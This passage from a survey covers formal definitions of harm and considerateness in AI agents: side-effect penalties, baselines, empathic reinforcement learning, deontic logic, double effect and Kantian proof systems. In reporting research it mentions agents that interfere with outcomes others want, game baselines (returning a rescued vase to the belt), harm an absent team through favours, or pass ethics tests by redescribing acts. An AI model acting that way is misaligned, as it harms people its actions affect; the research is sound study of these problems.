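The robot can also have a separate coefficient for each person. In another example, three agents are walking to an exit, and each loses 1 per step. Alice also loses 20 whenever somebody tramples her flowers, which lie on the shortest path. The robot walks through the garden if Alice's coefficient is 0 and goes around it if her coefficient is 1. If her coefficient is 10, the robot accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, so that Bob can't walk through either. The fence prevents Alice's loss of 20, so it is worth building only if her coefficient is above 2.5, or slightly higher when Bob's longer walk is included.

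Other versions reward the robot according to the prospects of whoever is worst off, or how many tasks the others could still start. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds a rule that gives higher coefficients to people with worse prospects, and suggests combining the value functions within a group by voting.

Rewarding the robot at the end creates an incentive never to finish, since a robot that keeps working is never judged on the state it leaves behind. The 2021 paper proves that the best policy does finish if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty and finishing is possible, because working forever would then add up to an infinite penalty.

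The main experiments use Craft World, a grid in which agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. There is only one key to the factory. When the agents work one after the other, an agent with α₂ = 0 leaves with the key, so the next agent can't make anything. With a small positive α₂, it puts the key back. At higher values, it also carries extra wood to the factory for the next agent, which lowers its own reward by 12.

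In a further test both agents work at the same time, and the robot receives a share of the other's rewards as they arrive:

| Robot's α₂ | Robot's behaviour | Robot's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

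The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the robot's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough to make the robot return it. Going second lowers the robot's reward by 8 and raises the other agent's by 8, so the robot does it only if it values the other's reward above its own. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving the other agent's reward a very small weight. But the programmers gave the robot the other agent's rewards, which are the hardest thing to find out about a real person.

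### Whose abilities count

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use an objective of nearly the same form. Their agent earns extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown later task:

β D(s) Σ p(i) V_i(s).

Here p(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and V_i(s) = γⁿ if the agent would need n steps to complete it. D(s) is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. Without discounting, this is a special case of the objective in *Be Considerate*, in which the next agent to use the environment is always the robot itself.

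A small invented example shows how much this matters. A robot has to cross a gridworld, a simulated room made of squares, and each step costs it 1. It has three routes:

- Four steps, straight through a vase, which breaks.
- Six steps, dragging a heavy crate in front of a door. The robot could drag it back, but Alice, who uses the room next, can't move it.
- Nine steps, disturbing nothing.

The low-impact agent is penalized for lost reachability, with β = 20 and the starting state as the baseline. Ignoring the robot's position, the room has four arrangements, since the vase can be whole or broken and the crate can be in either of two places. Breaking the vase puts two of the four out of reach, so d = 0.5 and the penalty is 10. Moving the crate adds no penalty because the robot can undo it.

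Alice's later return is −5 if the room is undisturbed, −15 if the vase is broken and −25 if she has to find a way round the crate. The considerate agent adds her return to its own reward, with α₁ = α₂ = γ = 1.

| Route | Task-only agent | Low-impact agent | Alice's later return | Considerate agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the vase | **−4** | −14 | −15 | −19 |
| Moving the crate | −6 | **−6** | −25 | −31 |
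| The long way round | −9 | −9 | −5 | **−14** |

The task-only agent breaks the vase. The low-impact agent blocks the door, which is the worst result for Alice. The considerate agent takes the long way round if α₂ is above 0.5, but breaks the vase if α₂ is below that.

The published version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) compares three similar agents in a simulated kitchen. When making a salad, the task-only agent left the fridge open and ruined the remaining ingredients. The agent that considered its own future tasks closed the fridge, and so did the considerate agent, because the next cook had the same abilities as the robot. In two other tests, the next cook's abilities differed from the robot's, and the considerate agent sometimes avoided side effects better than either of the others.

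The same group has taken the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define side effects in terms of what other agents can still do, and compute plans that minimise them. Weld and Etzioni wrote their dont-disturb constraints for this kind of planning. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend the method to some harms to what others know and believe, though only in certain cases.

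### Imagining oneself in another's place

If the robot doesn't know what others want, it could start from its own experience. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, build an agent that swaps places with another in imagination. It first learns in the ordinary way how good each situation is for itself. It then constructs the state in which the two have traded positions, looks up how good that would be for itself, and uses the answer as an estimate of the other's wellbeing. The agent chooses actions by

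w × (own value) + (1 − w) × (value after swapping),

where w is its selfishness.

In one gridworld, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives, up to 500. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which made them safer because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

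In another gridworld, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery is worth 1 to whoever takes it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A fully selfish robot hoards them. The division is most equal at w = 0.5, and at w = 0.25 the robot ends up with less than the human.

The programmers wrote the swapping procedure by hand, and the robot could imagine the cat's surroundings even when the cat was out of view. The larger assumption is that the other agent has the same likes and dislikes as the robot. This is reasonable for falls and collisions, but a robot that is rewarded for being plugged into a wall socket would treat plugging in the cat as good for the cat. Bussmann and colleagues suggest empathising only with negative rewards, or letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it.

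Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, avoid assuming shared tasks by using random reward functions, as in attainable utility preservation. They penalize the agent for reducing its own prospects under these functions and reward it for improving the prospects of someone in another position. Their tests are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The robot can get trapped in a vat itself, so it can learn that being inside one is bad.

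In the simplest test with a trapped person, a robot with only the side-effect penalty kept 99.7 percent of the vats intact and rescued the person 0.3 percent of the time. Adding the empathy bonus raised the rescue rate to 99.8 percent. In the simplest test without a trapped person, the robot with both the penalty and the bonus left 99.2 percent of the vats intact, but in another layout it left only 66.6 percent intact. The older empathic agent rescued people mainly when their vat was close to its route. The results are mostly good on this problem, but the researchers designed the vats so that the robot's experience would carry over to the person inside.

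### Baselines and interference

Every penalty for lost options needs a baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent a bad incentive in some situations. Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 that using the starting state as the baseline can lead to interference, where the agent prevents a change that somebody else wants. In their sushi restaurant example, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, every state that contains the dish is permanently out of reach, so agents with either of the two penalties above take the dish off the belt.

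The agent has no such reason if the baseline is the state that would have resulted had it done nothing from the start, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But this baseline causes a problem when the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

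The 2018 paper therefore recommends comparing each state with the result of doing nothing for the last step only. To catch delayed effects, the agent also simulates what would happen if it did nothing from then on. The 2020 paper on future tasks returns to comparing with inaction from the start, because of a case in which an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the 2018 paper's stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. To stop the agent from putting the vase it rescued from the belt back on, the 2020 paper suggests rewarding it for every state in which the vase is safe, instead of for the act of removing it.

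Doing nothing can also be a terrible baseline. In a car on a winding road, it leads to a crash, and compared with a crash, the driver would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but nobody has a general method for finding such policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which the baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. The proposal uses this baseline to judge an agent's performance, but a designer could also use it to measure side effects wherever a human is available to decide.

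Krakovna and colleagues also gave interference a formal definition in 2020. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent has only the extra reward for future tasks. If any policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Their remedy is to give credit for each future task only up to what the baseline would have achieved:

min{ V_i(s), V_i(b) }.

With no task to do, the agent can't beat the baseline policy, so it has no reason to touch the sushi. In the experiments, using the baseline reduced interference from once per episode to never. When a neural network estimated the values, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. A puzzle with three boxes and three coins required the network because the exact method ran out of memory. In that puzzle, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without any penalty.

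The proof covers only deterministic environments. Suppose a person walks into a room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should let that happen, but otherwise avoid breaking the vase itself. To do this, it would need to know which case it was in, and outside a simulation nobody can rerun the same events to find out.

A considerate agent that knows the customer wants to eat has less reason to take the sushi. In the basic version of *Be Considerate*, however, value functions count only what happens after the robot finishes its task. If people could act while the robot worked, it would gain by delaying a customer's meal until the task was done. The simultaneous version counts the meal whenever the customer eats it.

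The considerate agent can also interfere on someone's behalf. The fence that protects Alice's flowers makes Bob walk further, and Bob had no say in it. An agent that earns reward for helping has a reason to intervene in any conflict where its coefficients favour one side. The losses-only version limits this, but it uses the starting state as its baseline, so the agent again has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it.

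### Others with malicious or unfamiliar aims

The formulas do not distinguish good aims from bad ones. Suppose a burglar would gain 50 from an unlocked house and the owner would lose 40. A robot that gives both the same coefficient leaves the door unlocked. The worst-case version protects the owner here, but it would protect the burglar if the burglar had the lower return.

Setting the burglar's coefficient to zero stops the robot from helping the burglar, but also lets it do anything to them. A negative coefficient is worse, since the robot would then seek out ways to harm them. Alamdari and colleagues suggest the more precise approach of putting negative weights on particular activities. For example, if a deer eats the vegetables in a garden, the robot could build a fence to prevent that and leave the deer free to do everything else. This seems right, but someone now has to list the activities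 that don't deserve protection, and the method was attractive because it needed no list.

Random reward functions don't solve the problem either. They give the robot a reason to free anyone whose options are restricted, so it has as much reason to free a burglar locked in a cupboard as a child trapped in a vat.

Problems can also arise when people's aims are honest but the robot misjudges them. *Be Considerate* suggests learning the value functions by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but doesn't test any of these. Even correct value functions may use different scales. If Alice's rewards run into the thousands and Bob's stay below ten, the robot will mostly serve Alice unless the designer chooses coefficients that make the two comparable. *Be Considerate* also warns that someone could set the coefficients to harm people deliberately or treat them unfairly.

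### Results from 2025 and 2026

The method has worked well in small simulated worlds, but there is much less evidence that it works elsewhere. The 2025 vat experiments still use grids, and the researchers who ran them say their environment is not complex enough. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on agents built on language models has measured side effects during evaluation instead of training agents to avoid them.

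Some researchers have begun to apply these ideas to such agents. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals of attainable utility preservation with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A favour counts as harmful if it lowers the reward of anyone except the agent it was meant to help. On tasks set up as traps, 43.7 percent of completed favours harmed the absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

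*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) treats harm to the recipient as a constraint instead of a penalty. The agent pursues its own objective only among actions that satisfy the constraint. This prevents a large task reward from outweighing harm, which can happen when harm is a penalty weighted by any finite caring coefficient.

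## When causing harm is permitted: duties, intentions and double effect

A harmful action can still be permitted, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open or a court sends someone to prison. An agent with only a harm penalty decides whether to act by weighing the harm against the benefits. In most moral and legal traditions, the answer also depends on the agent's duties and intentions, and researchers in machine ethics have tried to write such rules in logic.

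### Deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its basic operator is O, and O(p) means that p ought to be the case. An act p is forbidden if O(not p), and permitted if it isn't forbidden. The standard version has two further principles. The first is that if O(p) and O(if p then q), then O(q). The second is that O(p) and O(not p) can't both be true.

These principles cause trouble when a duty applies only after the agent has broken another one. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. Here is a version for a road-repair robot:

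1. The robot ought not to spill oil.
2. It ought to be that if the robot doesn't spill oil, it doesn't close the road.
3. If the robot spills oil, it ought to close the road.
4. The robot has spilled oil.

The four sentences contradict each other, although they seem reasonable together. The first two imply that the robot ought not to close the road, and the last two imply that it ought to. A theorem prover can derive anything from a contradiction, including a duty to spill more oil. Real machines do break rules, so they need instructions for what to do afterwards.

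The usual remedy is a dyadic operator, O{A|B}, which means that A is obligatory in context B. Closing the road is then a duty if there is a spill, keeping it open is a duty if there isn't, and the two duties don't conflict. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) encodes José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic logic in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that can check and search for proofs.

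### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect permits some harms that an agent foresees but doesn't intend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender means only to survive and uses no more force than necessary. Later versions have four conditions:

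1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

The standard example compares two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. One attacks a military target and foresees the civilian deaths, while the other kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Under the doctrine, only the first attack can be permissible. The fourth condition matters as much as the others, since a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, whatever the doctor intends.

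Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translate these conditions into a calculus that records what is true at each moment and has operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. Let Γ be everything the agent's programmers have told it about the world, and let μ give each effect a utility. An action complies with the doctrine if it passes four clauses:

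- **Act.** Γ doesn't prove that the action is forbidden.
- **Proportion.** Up to a time horizon H, the total μ of what the action makes true, minus the total μ of what it makes false, is above a threshold γ.
- **Intention.** Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, and doesn't prove that it intends any bad one.
- **Means.** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

To test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one, they delete every formula in Γ that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer happens, the bad effect was a means. They also describe a fifth clause, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but leave it out because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

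### The switch and the footbridge

Their two simulations use a runaway trolley about to kill two people. In the switch case, the agent can divert it onto a second track, where it will kill a third person. In the other case, usually set on a footbridge, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which stops it. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

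| Clause | Switch | Push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | Passes: no rule forbids it | Passes: no rule forbids it |
| Proportion | Passes: one death instead of two, a gain of 1 | Passes: the same gain |
| Intention | Passes: the agent intends to save the two, and nothing proves that it intends the third death | Passes, for the same reason |
| Means | Passes: without the third person, the trolley still changes track and the two live | Fails: without the third person, nothing stops the trolley |

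The program therefore permits the switch and prohibits the push, which matches what most people say. The computations took a little over four seconds in total.

Oddly, the push passes the intention clause. The calculus has a rule that turns an agent's known obligations into intentions, and the programmers had told the agent that it ought to save the two people. They had told it nothing about the third, so it has no provable intention to kill the person it pushes under the trolley. Only the means clause distinguishes the two cases.

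That clause can prohibit ordinary medical treatment. Suppose a drug relieves a patient's pain but also makes the patient drowsy. Deleting every formula about the patient also deletes the pain relief, so the drowsiness counts as a means and the clause prohibits the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object, which is nearly always the case in medicine.

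Unlike some versions of the doctrine, the clauses also don't require the agent to look for the least harmful option. If a lever can send a trolley away from five people and towards either one person or two, both choices pass.

In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. This death is a means, so the program would prohibit pulling the lever, which many philosophers think is permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a "doctrine of triple effect" that allows harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't intend it. In this calculus, that amounts to dropping the means clause, but the program would then also permit the push, which passes every other clause.

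### Intention in a causal model

Checking the intention clause requires access to what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Nobody can distinguish the two systems by this one action, and nobody can verify that a system complies if it reveals nothing about its inner workings.

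Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead calculate intentions from an agent's beliefs and utilities. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have no reason to act once that effect was guaranteed. Let a be the action and X a set of variables that it affects. The agent intends to affect X if

E[U(a)] ≤ max E[U(a′, X ← Xₐ)],

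and no smaller set meets the condition. The maximum runs over a reference set of alternative actions a′, and Xₐ stands for the values that X takes under a. Each variable in such a set counts as one the agent intends to affect. This covers a bomber who wants two people dead, and who would still plant the bomb if one of them were going to die anyway. Among the outcomes the agent thinks possible, it intends the one with the highest expected utility.

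In a switch case with five people on the main track and one on the side track, suppose each death has a utility of −1. Pulling the lever then gives −1. If the five were guaranteed to survive, leaving the lever alone would be better, at 0, so the agent intends to save them. If the one were guaranteed to die, leaving the lever alone would still be worse, at −6, so the agent doesn't intend that death.

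In the loop case, whether the agent intends to kill depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose it has separate variables for hitting the person, the person's death and the trolley's stopping, and the hit causes the other two. If the person would be hit anyway, leaving the lever alone is as good as pulling it, so the agent intends to hit the person. If only the death were guaranteed, leaving the lever alone wouldn't stop the trolley and all six would die, so the agent doesn't intend to kill. But if the modeller leaves out the hit and has the death itself stop the trolley, the agent does intend to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this second model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the person without killing them.

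The push has the same causal structure as the loop, so the two approaches disagree. In the causal approach, whether the pusher intends the death depends on which variables the modeller chooses. In the calculus, it can't be proved under either description that the pusher intends the death, but the death is a means under both, because the test removes the whole person.

The modeller's choice of reference set can also change which intentions are attributed to an agent, just as the choice of default action can change whether an act counts as harm. Suppose someone can either save George or ruin a new pair of shoes to save Tom and Jim, and chooses George. Each life is worth 10, the shoes are worth 10.5 and any rescue subtracts 1, so saving George gives 9 and saving the other two gives 8.5. If the only alternative in the reference set is doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save George. If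 the set also includes saving Tom and Jim, the rescuer intends to spare the shoes as well.

The two groups also disagree about whether intentions can be inferred from utilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they often can't, since winning a million dollars has high utility but few people intend to do it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the agent's beliefs about probability in their definition, but it still implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot. They concede that "hopes" would be a better word.

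*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) identifies a more serious problem with the 2018 definition. For example, an algorithm might recommend videos and earn a reward when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best possible outcome for the algorithm but not one it can influence. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user is asleep. The revised definition guarantees an outcome only in particular situations, so an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

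Ward and colleagues also turn the idea into a behavioural test, which checks whether an agent changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the test agrees with their definition for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain. When a user feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the language model GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. It recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, so by this test it had intended to get the user help.

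The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The model more likely refused because the extra sentence made the danger more obvious, but the test, taken at face value, would show that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a definition based on law, under which an agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A system that learns by trial and error without a model of the world might meet the first condition through its rewards, but it is doubtful whether it has beliefs. Researchers still have no agreed formal definition of intention, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

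### Kant in a proof assistant

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is to act only on a principle that one could will everyone to follow. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds this rule to the dyadic logic in Isabelle with about 100 lines of code. Each principle, or maxim, has the form (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do A to achieve goal G". The rule prohibits a maxim if A would no longer achieve G once everyone acted on the maxim.

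The proof that lying is wrong has three steps:

1. A liar's goal requires somebody to believe a falsehood.
2. If everyone tells that falsehood, nobody believes it.
3. So if everyone acted on the maxim, the goal would fail, and the maxim is prohibited.

A joke doesn't require anyone to believe it, so the first step fails and Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) builds a similar test from a logic of agents' wills. It can distinguish a murderer from a surgeon who makes the same cut in a consenting patient. Surgery still saves lives if every surgeon performs it. But if everyone murdered rivals to get jobs, someone who got a job that way would be murdered for it in turn.

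However, in Olson's logic, anyone who wills something also wills everything it entails. If bombing a factory entails civilian deaths, the bomber wills those deaths, and the distinction between intended and foreseen harm that double effect relies on disappears. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that a logic of intention must reject this principle, because someone can go to the dentist expecting pain without intending it. They reject it even for statements that the agent knows are equivalent. A patient may accept a treatment intending a 50 percent chance of keeping their teeth, without intending a 50 percent chance of losing them. In their logic, what an agent intends depends partly on the decision it faces.

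### Outcomes that are good enough

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, judge actions by their results, but require only that the results be good enough, not the best possible. Each agent assigns a weight to each of its values and scores every proposition about the world on each value. A proposition is acceptable to the agent if its score on each value is at least that value's weight.

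Suppose an agent gives privacy a weight of 1 and law enforcement a weight of 2. A proposition that scores 2 on privacy and 1 on law enforcement is unacceptable, because the extra point for privacy can't make up for the shortfall in law enforcement, so the agent should avoid actions that bring it about. A proposition that scores 1 on privacy and 3 on law enforcement is acceptable.

The switch and the push get the same verdict because only results count, and both leave one person dead and two alive. Distinguishing them would require adding a proposition about how the person died.

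### What the programmer supplies

All these systems depend on facts and labels that people enter by hand. In the trolley simulations only death has a negative utility, so non-fatal injuries don't affect the proportion clause. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also supplied the duty to save the two people, though they would have preferred the agent to derive it.

Missing information tends to make these systems more permissive. The act clause passes if nothing proves the action forbidden, and Olson's rule permits any maxim that leads to no contradiction. In one of Olson's examples, the rule prohibits a false promise to repay money because people stop believing promises when others break them. If that fact is missing, the contradiction can't be proved and the rule permits the false promise.

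Singh replies that the proofs need few facts, most of them uncontroversial, and that Isabelle can list the ones it used. This is an advantage over a neural network that gives only a verdict. But the list doesn't show which facts are missing, and the facts are harder to supply for Singh's own example of a drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital.

Whether people call an effect intended may depend on a moral judgment. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People may say that this person intended the death, but not say the same of someone who diverts the trolley to save five lives. If researchers adjust a definition of intention until it fits such judgments,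 they can't then use that definition as independent evidence of what is permissible.

### Redescribing the act

Even with the right facts, an agent can often pass a test by describing its action differently. Olson points out that a murder can truthfully be described as "destroys a collection of cells", which might pass. In Singh's system, a man named John Doe can pass with a maxim of lying for money if it applies only to people with his name, because few people have that name.

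Olson guards against this second trick by leaving circumstances out of maxims. But circumstances are sometimes essential. Kant's critics have long asked whether one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in treating this as lying to a liar, since the murderer conceals his plans. Isabelle then proves the lie permissible. Singh suggests that future systems could learn which circumstances are morally relevant, but that would bring back the human judgment the formal rule was meant to reduce.

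Double effect has its own version of this difficulty, known as the problem of closeness. Someone who pushes a person off a footbridge could say that they intended only to stop the trolley with a body, and that the death was a side effect. The philosopher Warren Quinn answered by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim to further a purpose. The means clause works in much the same way, because it removes the person and not just the death, so the pusher's excuse fails. This seems the best reply available, but it is too broad, because a soldier who throws himself on a grenade also saves others by means of his own body, and most people consider that heroic.

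### Moral theories that conflict

Philosophers disagree about the trolley cases that researchers use as tests. Some treat people's reactions as evidence for double effect, while others doubt that the doctrine explains those reactions. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make the problem famous, eventually argued that a bystander shouldn't pull the lever. An experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues also showed that people apply different moral standards to robots than to humans in these dilemmas, so a rule that fits judgments about people may not fit judgments about machines.

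One response is to build systems in which the moral theory is a replaceable part. Singh builds on LogiKEy, a framework that encodes deontic logics inside the general logic of a proof assistant, so that researchers can swap one theory for another and rerun the same tests. Singh compared three versions. Plain deontic logic passed none of eight tests, an older formalisation of Kant by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the new one passed all eight. Singh chose the tests to measure faithfulness to Kant, so passing them is not evidence that Kant was right.

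*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a project that encoded Aristotelian rules, Kant's imperative and Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant in a single programming language. Changing an agent's values in the system of Wyner and colleagues requires only new weights and scores. Such frameworks make it much easier to see which assumption produces which verdict, but somebody still has to choose the theory or values a deployed agent will follow.

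## Defining whose preferences exist in a physical world

Every definition of harm above starts from a list of people and a utility for each. In the autonomous car example, an outcome can count as harm to Bob because a modeller included him and gave him a utility of 1 when unhurt. A complete physical description of the road would give the position of every particle, but it wouldn't specify which particles belong to Bob and which to the steering wheel, or what Bob wants.

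Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (*Synthese*, 2015), Caspar Oesterheld tries to derive both the individuals and their preferences from physics, rather than requiring someone to supply them.

### Agents made of the same matter as the world

Oesterheld calls earlier formalisations, such as that of the economist John Harsanyi, dualist. In these models, an agent stands outside the world, observes it, acts on it and has a utility function fixed in advance. Physical laws can't affect its thoughts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two fictional agents. Alexei plays a video game and can think of himself as indivisible and unchanging, whereas Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve. A dualist model can't be used to work out which objects matter or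 what they want, because both must be specified in advance.

Oesterheld therefore uses a cellular automaton as the world. In a cellular automaton, cells change state at the same time according to a fixed rule. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell is alive or dead. A cellular automaton is much simpler than real physics but can still contain agents. According to *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, some patterns in the Game of Life work as computers and could build things by firing smaller patterns at each other.

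A world is a triple (C, S, d), where C is a countable set of cells, S is a finite set of possible cell states, and d is the function that maps each state of the whole world to the next. A history h lists the state of the world at every time step. A structure, str, is any finite set of cells together with their states, and str@i means that this structure exists at time step i. Every structure at every time step is a candidate agent, whether it looks like an animal, half an animal or a patch of empty space.

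The time step matters because utility functions apply to whole histories. Without the time step, two identical structures at different times would have the same utility function, so each would have to care about the other as much as itself.

### Inferring what a structure wants

Someone who discovered an odd organism could try to infer what it wants by putting it in different environments and watching what it changes. If some quantity kept rising, the organism might want that quantity to rise. But entropy rises almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so a rise in entropy would not be evidence that the organism wants it. Very complicated or specific goals are also less plausible before any observation.

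Oesterheld captures these considerations with Bayes' theorem:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

Here u is a utility function that gives every possible history a number.

- P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of u before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior devised by Ray Solomonoff, which gives a goal less probability the more symbols a program needs to describe it.
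- P(str@i | u) is the likelihood. It is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure here at step i.
- P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) × P(u) over all utility functions, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

The chooser is imaginary. Oesterheld adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, the structure has no true intentions, so the posterior cannot be incorrect about them.

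The welfare of a structure is its average utility, weighted by the posterior:

U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h), summed over all u.

The value of a history is the total welfare of every structure at every time step:

W(h) = Σᵢ Σ_str Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h).

This sum also includes stones and other meaningless structures. Oesterheld expects them to have a high posterior only for constant utility functions, which give every history the same number and so shouldn't affect any decision.

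### A pattern of three cells

Suppose a pattern occupies three cells, each black or white, so there are eight possible patterns. Another cell, the lamp, can be on or off. The two candidate utility functions are u_lamp, which is 1 if the lamp stays on throughout the history and 0 otherwise, and u₀, which is always 0.

Describing u_lamp takes two more bits than describing u₀. Each extra bit halves the prior, so the priors are 0.2 for u_lamp and 0.8 for u₀. Suppose also that the three cells hold the pattern black-white-black, and that only this pattern keeps the lamp on.

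*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a nearly rational chooser that can supply the likelihoods. It picks one of the best options with a fixed probability, here 0.9, and otherwise picks one of the rest. If it wants the lamp on, it picks black-white-black with probability 0.9. If it is indifferent, it picks each pattern with probability 1/8.

| Utility function | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
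| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u_lamp | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| u₀ | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The pattern's welfare is 0.64 if the lamp stays on and 0 if it doesn't. A pattern that lasts 100 time steps contributes 64, because each step counts separately.

If six of the eight patterns kept the lamp on, the chooser would divide its 0.9 probability among them, so the likelihood would be 0.15 and the posterior only 0.23. The formula discounts rising entropy in the same way.

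### Blank space, stones and thermostats

Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum, and a rough calculation suggests that they would. Suppose a region contains 200 blank cells, and one candidate goal is for the region to be blank at this moment. Suppose also that this goal takes 60 bits more to describe than indifference, which makes its prior 2⁶⁰ times lower. An indifferent chooser would leave all 200 cells blank with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, but a chooser with that goal would almost certainly do so. The posterior therefore favours the goal by about 2¹⁴⁰ to 1, so empty space counts as an agent with a satisfied preference for being empty.

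Oesterheld expects the prior to weed out goals tailored to a particular structure. This works for irregular patterns, which take about as many bits to describe as they have cells, but it fails for regular ones.

Orseau and colleagues offer a possible remedy. They compare explanations of a system as an agent, which pursues a goal, with explanations of it as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. If both kinds start out equally likely,

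P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, weighted by their priors, and M_d is the same for the device explanations. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its path and a wish to reach the ground doesn't. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo looks like an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat falls on the borderline, since both descriptions are about equally simple.

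Under this test, blank space would be a device, because "always blank" is much shorter than a goal that has to specify a place and a time. In the lamp example, if device explanations gave black-white-black a probability of 0.84 and the agent explanations together gave it 0.28, the probability that the pattern is an agent would be 0.25. The weight of its wish for the lamp would then fall from 0.64 to 0.16.

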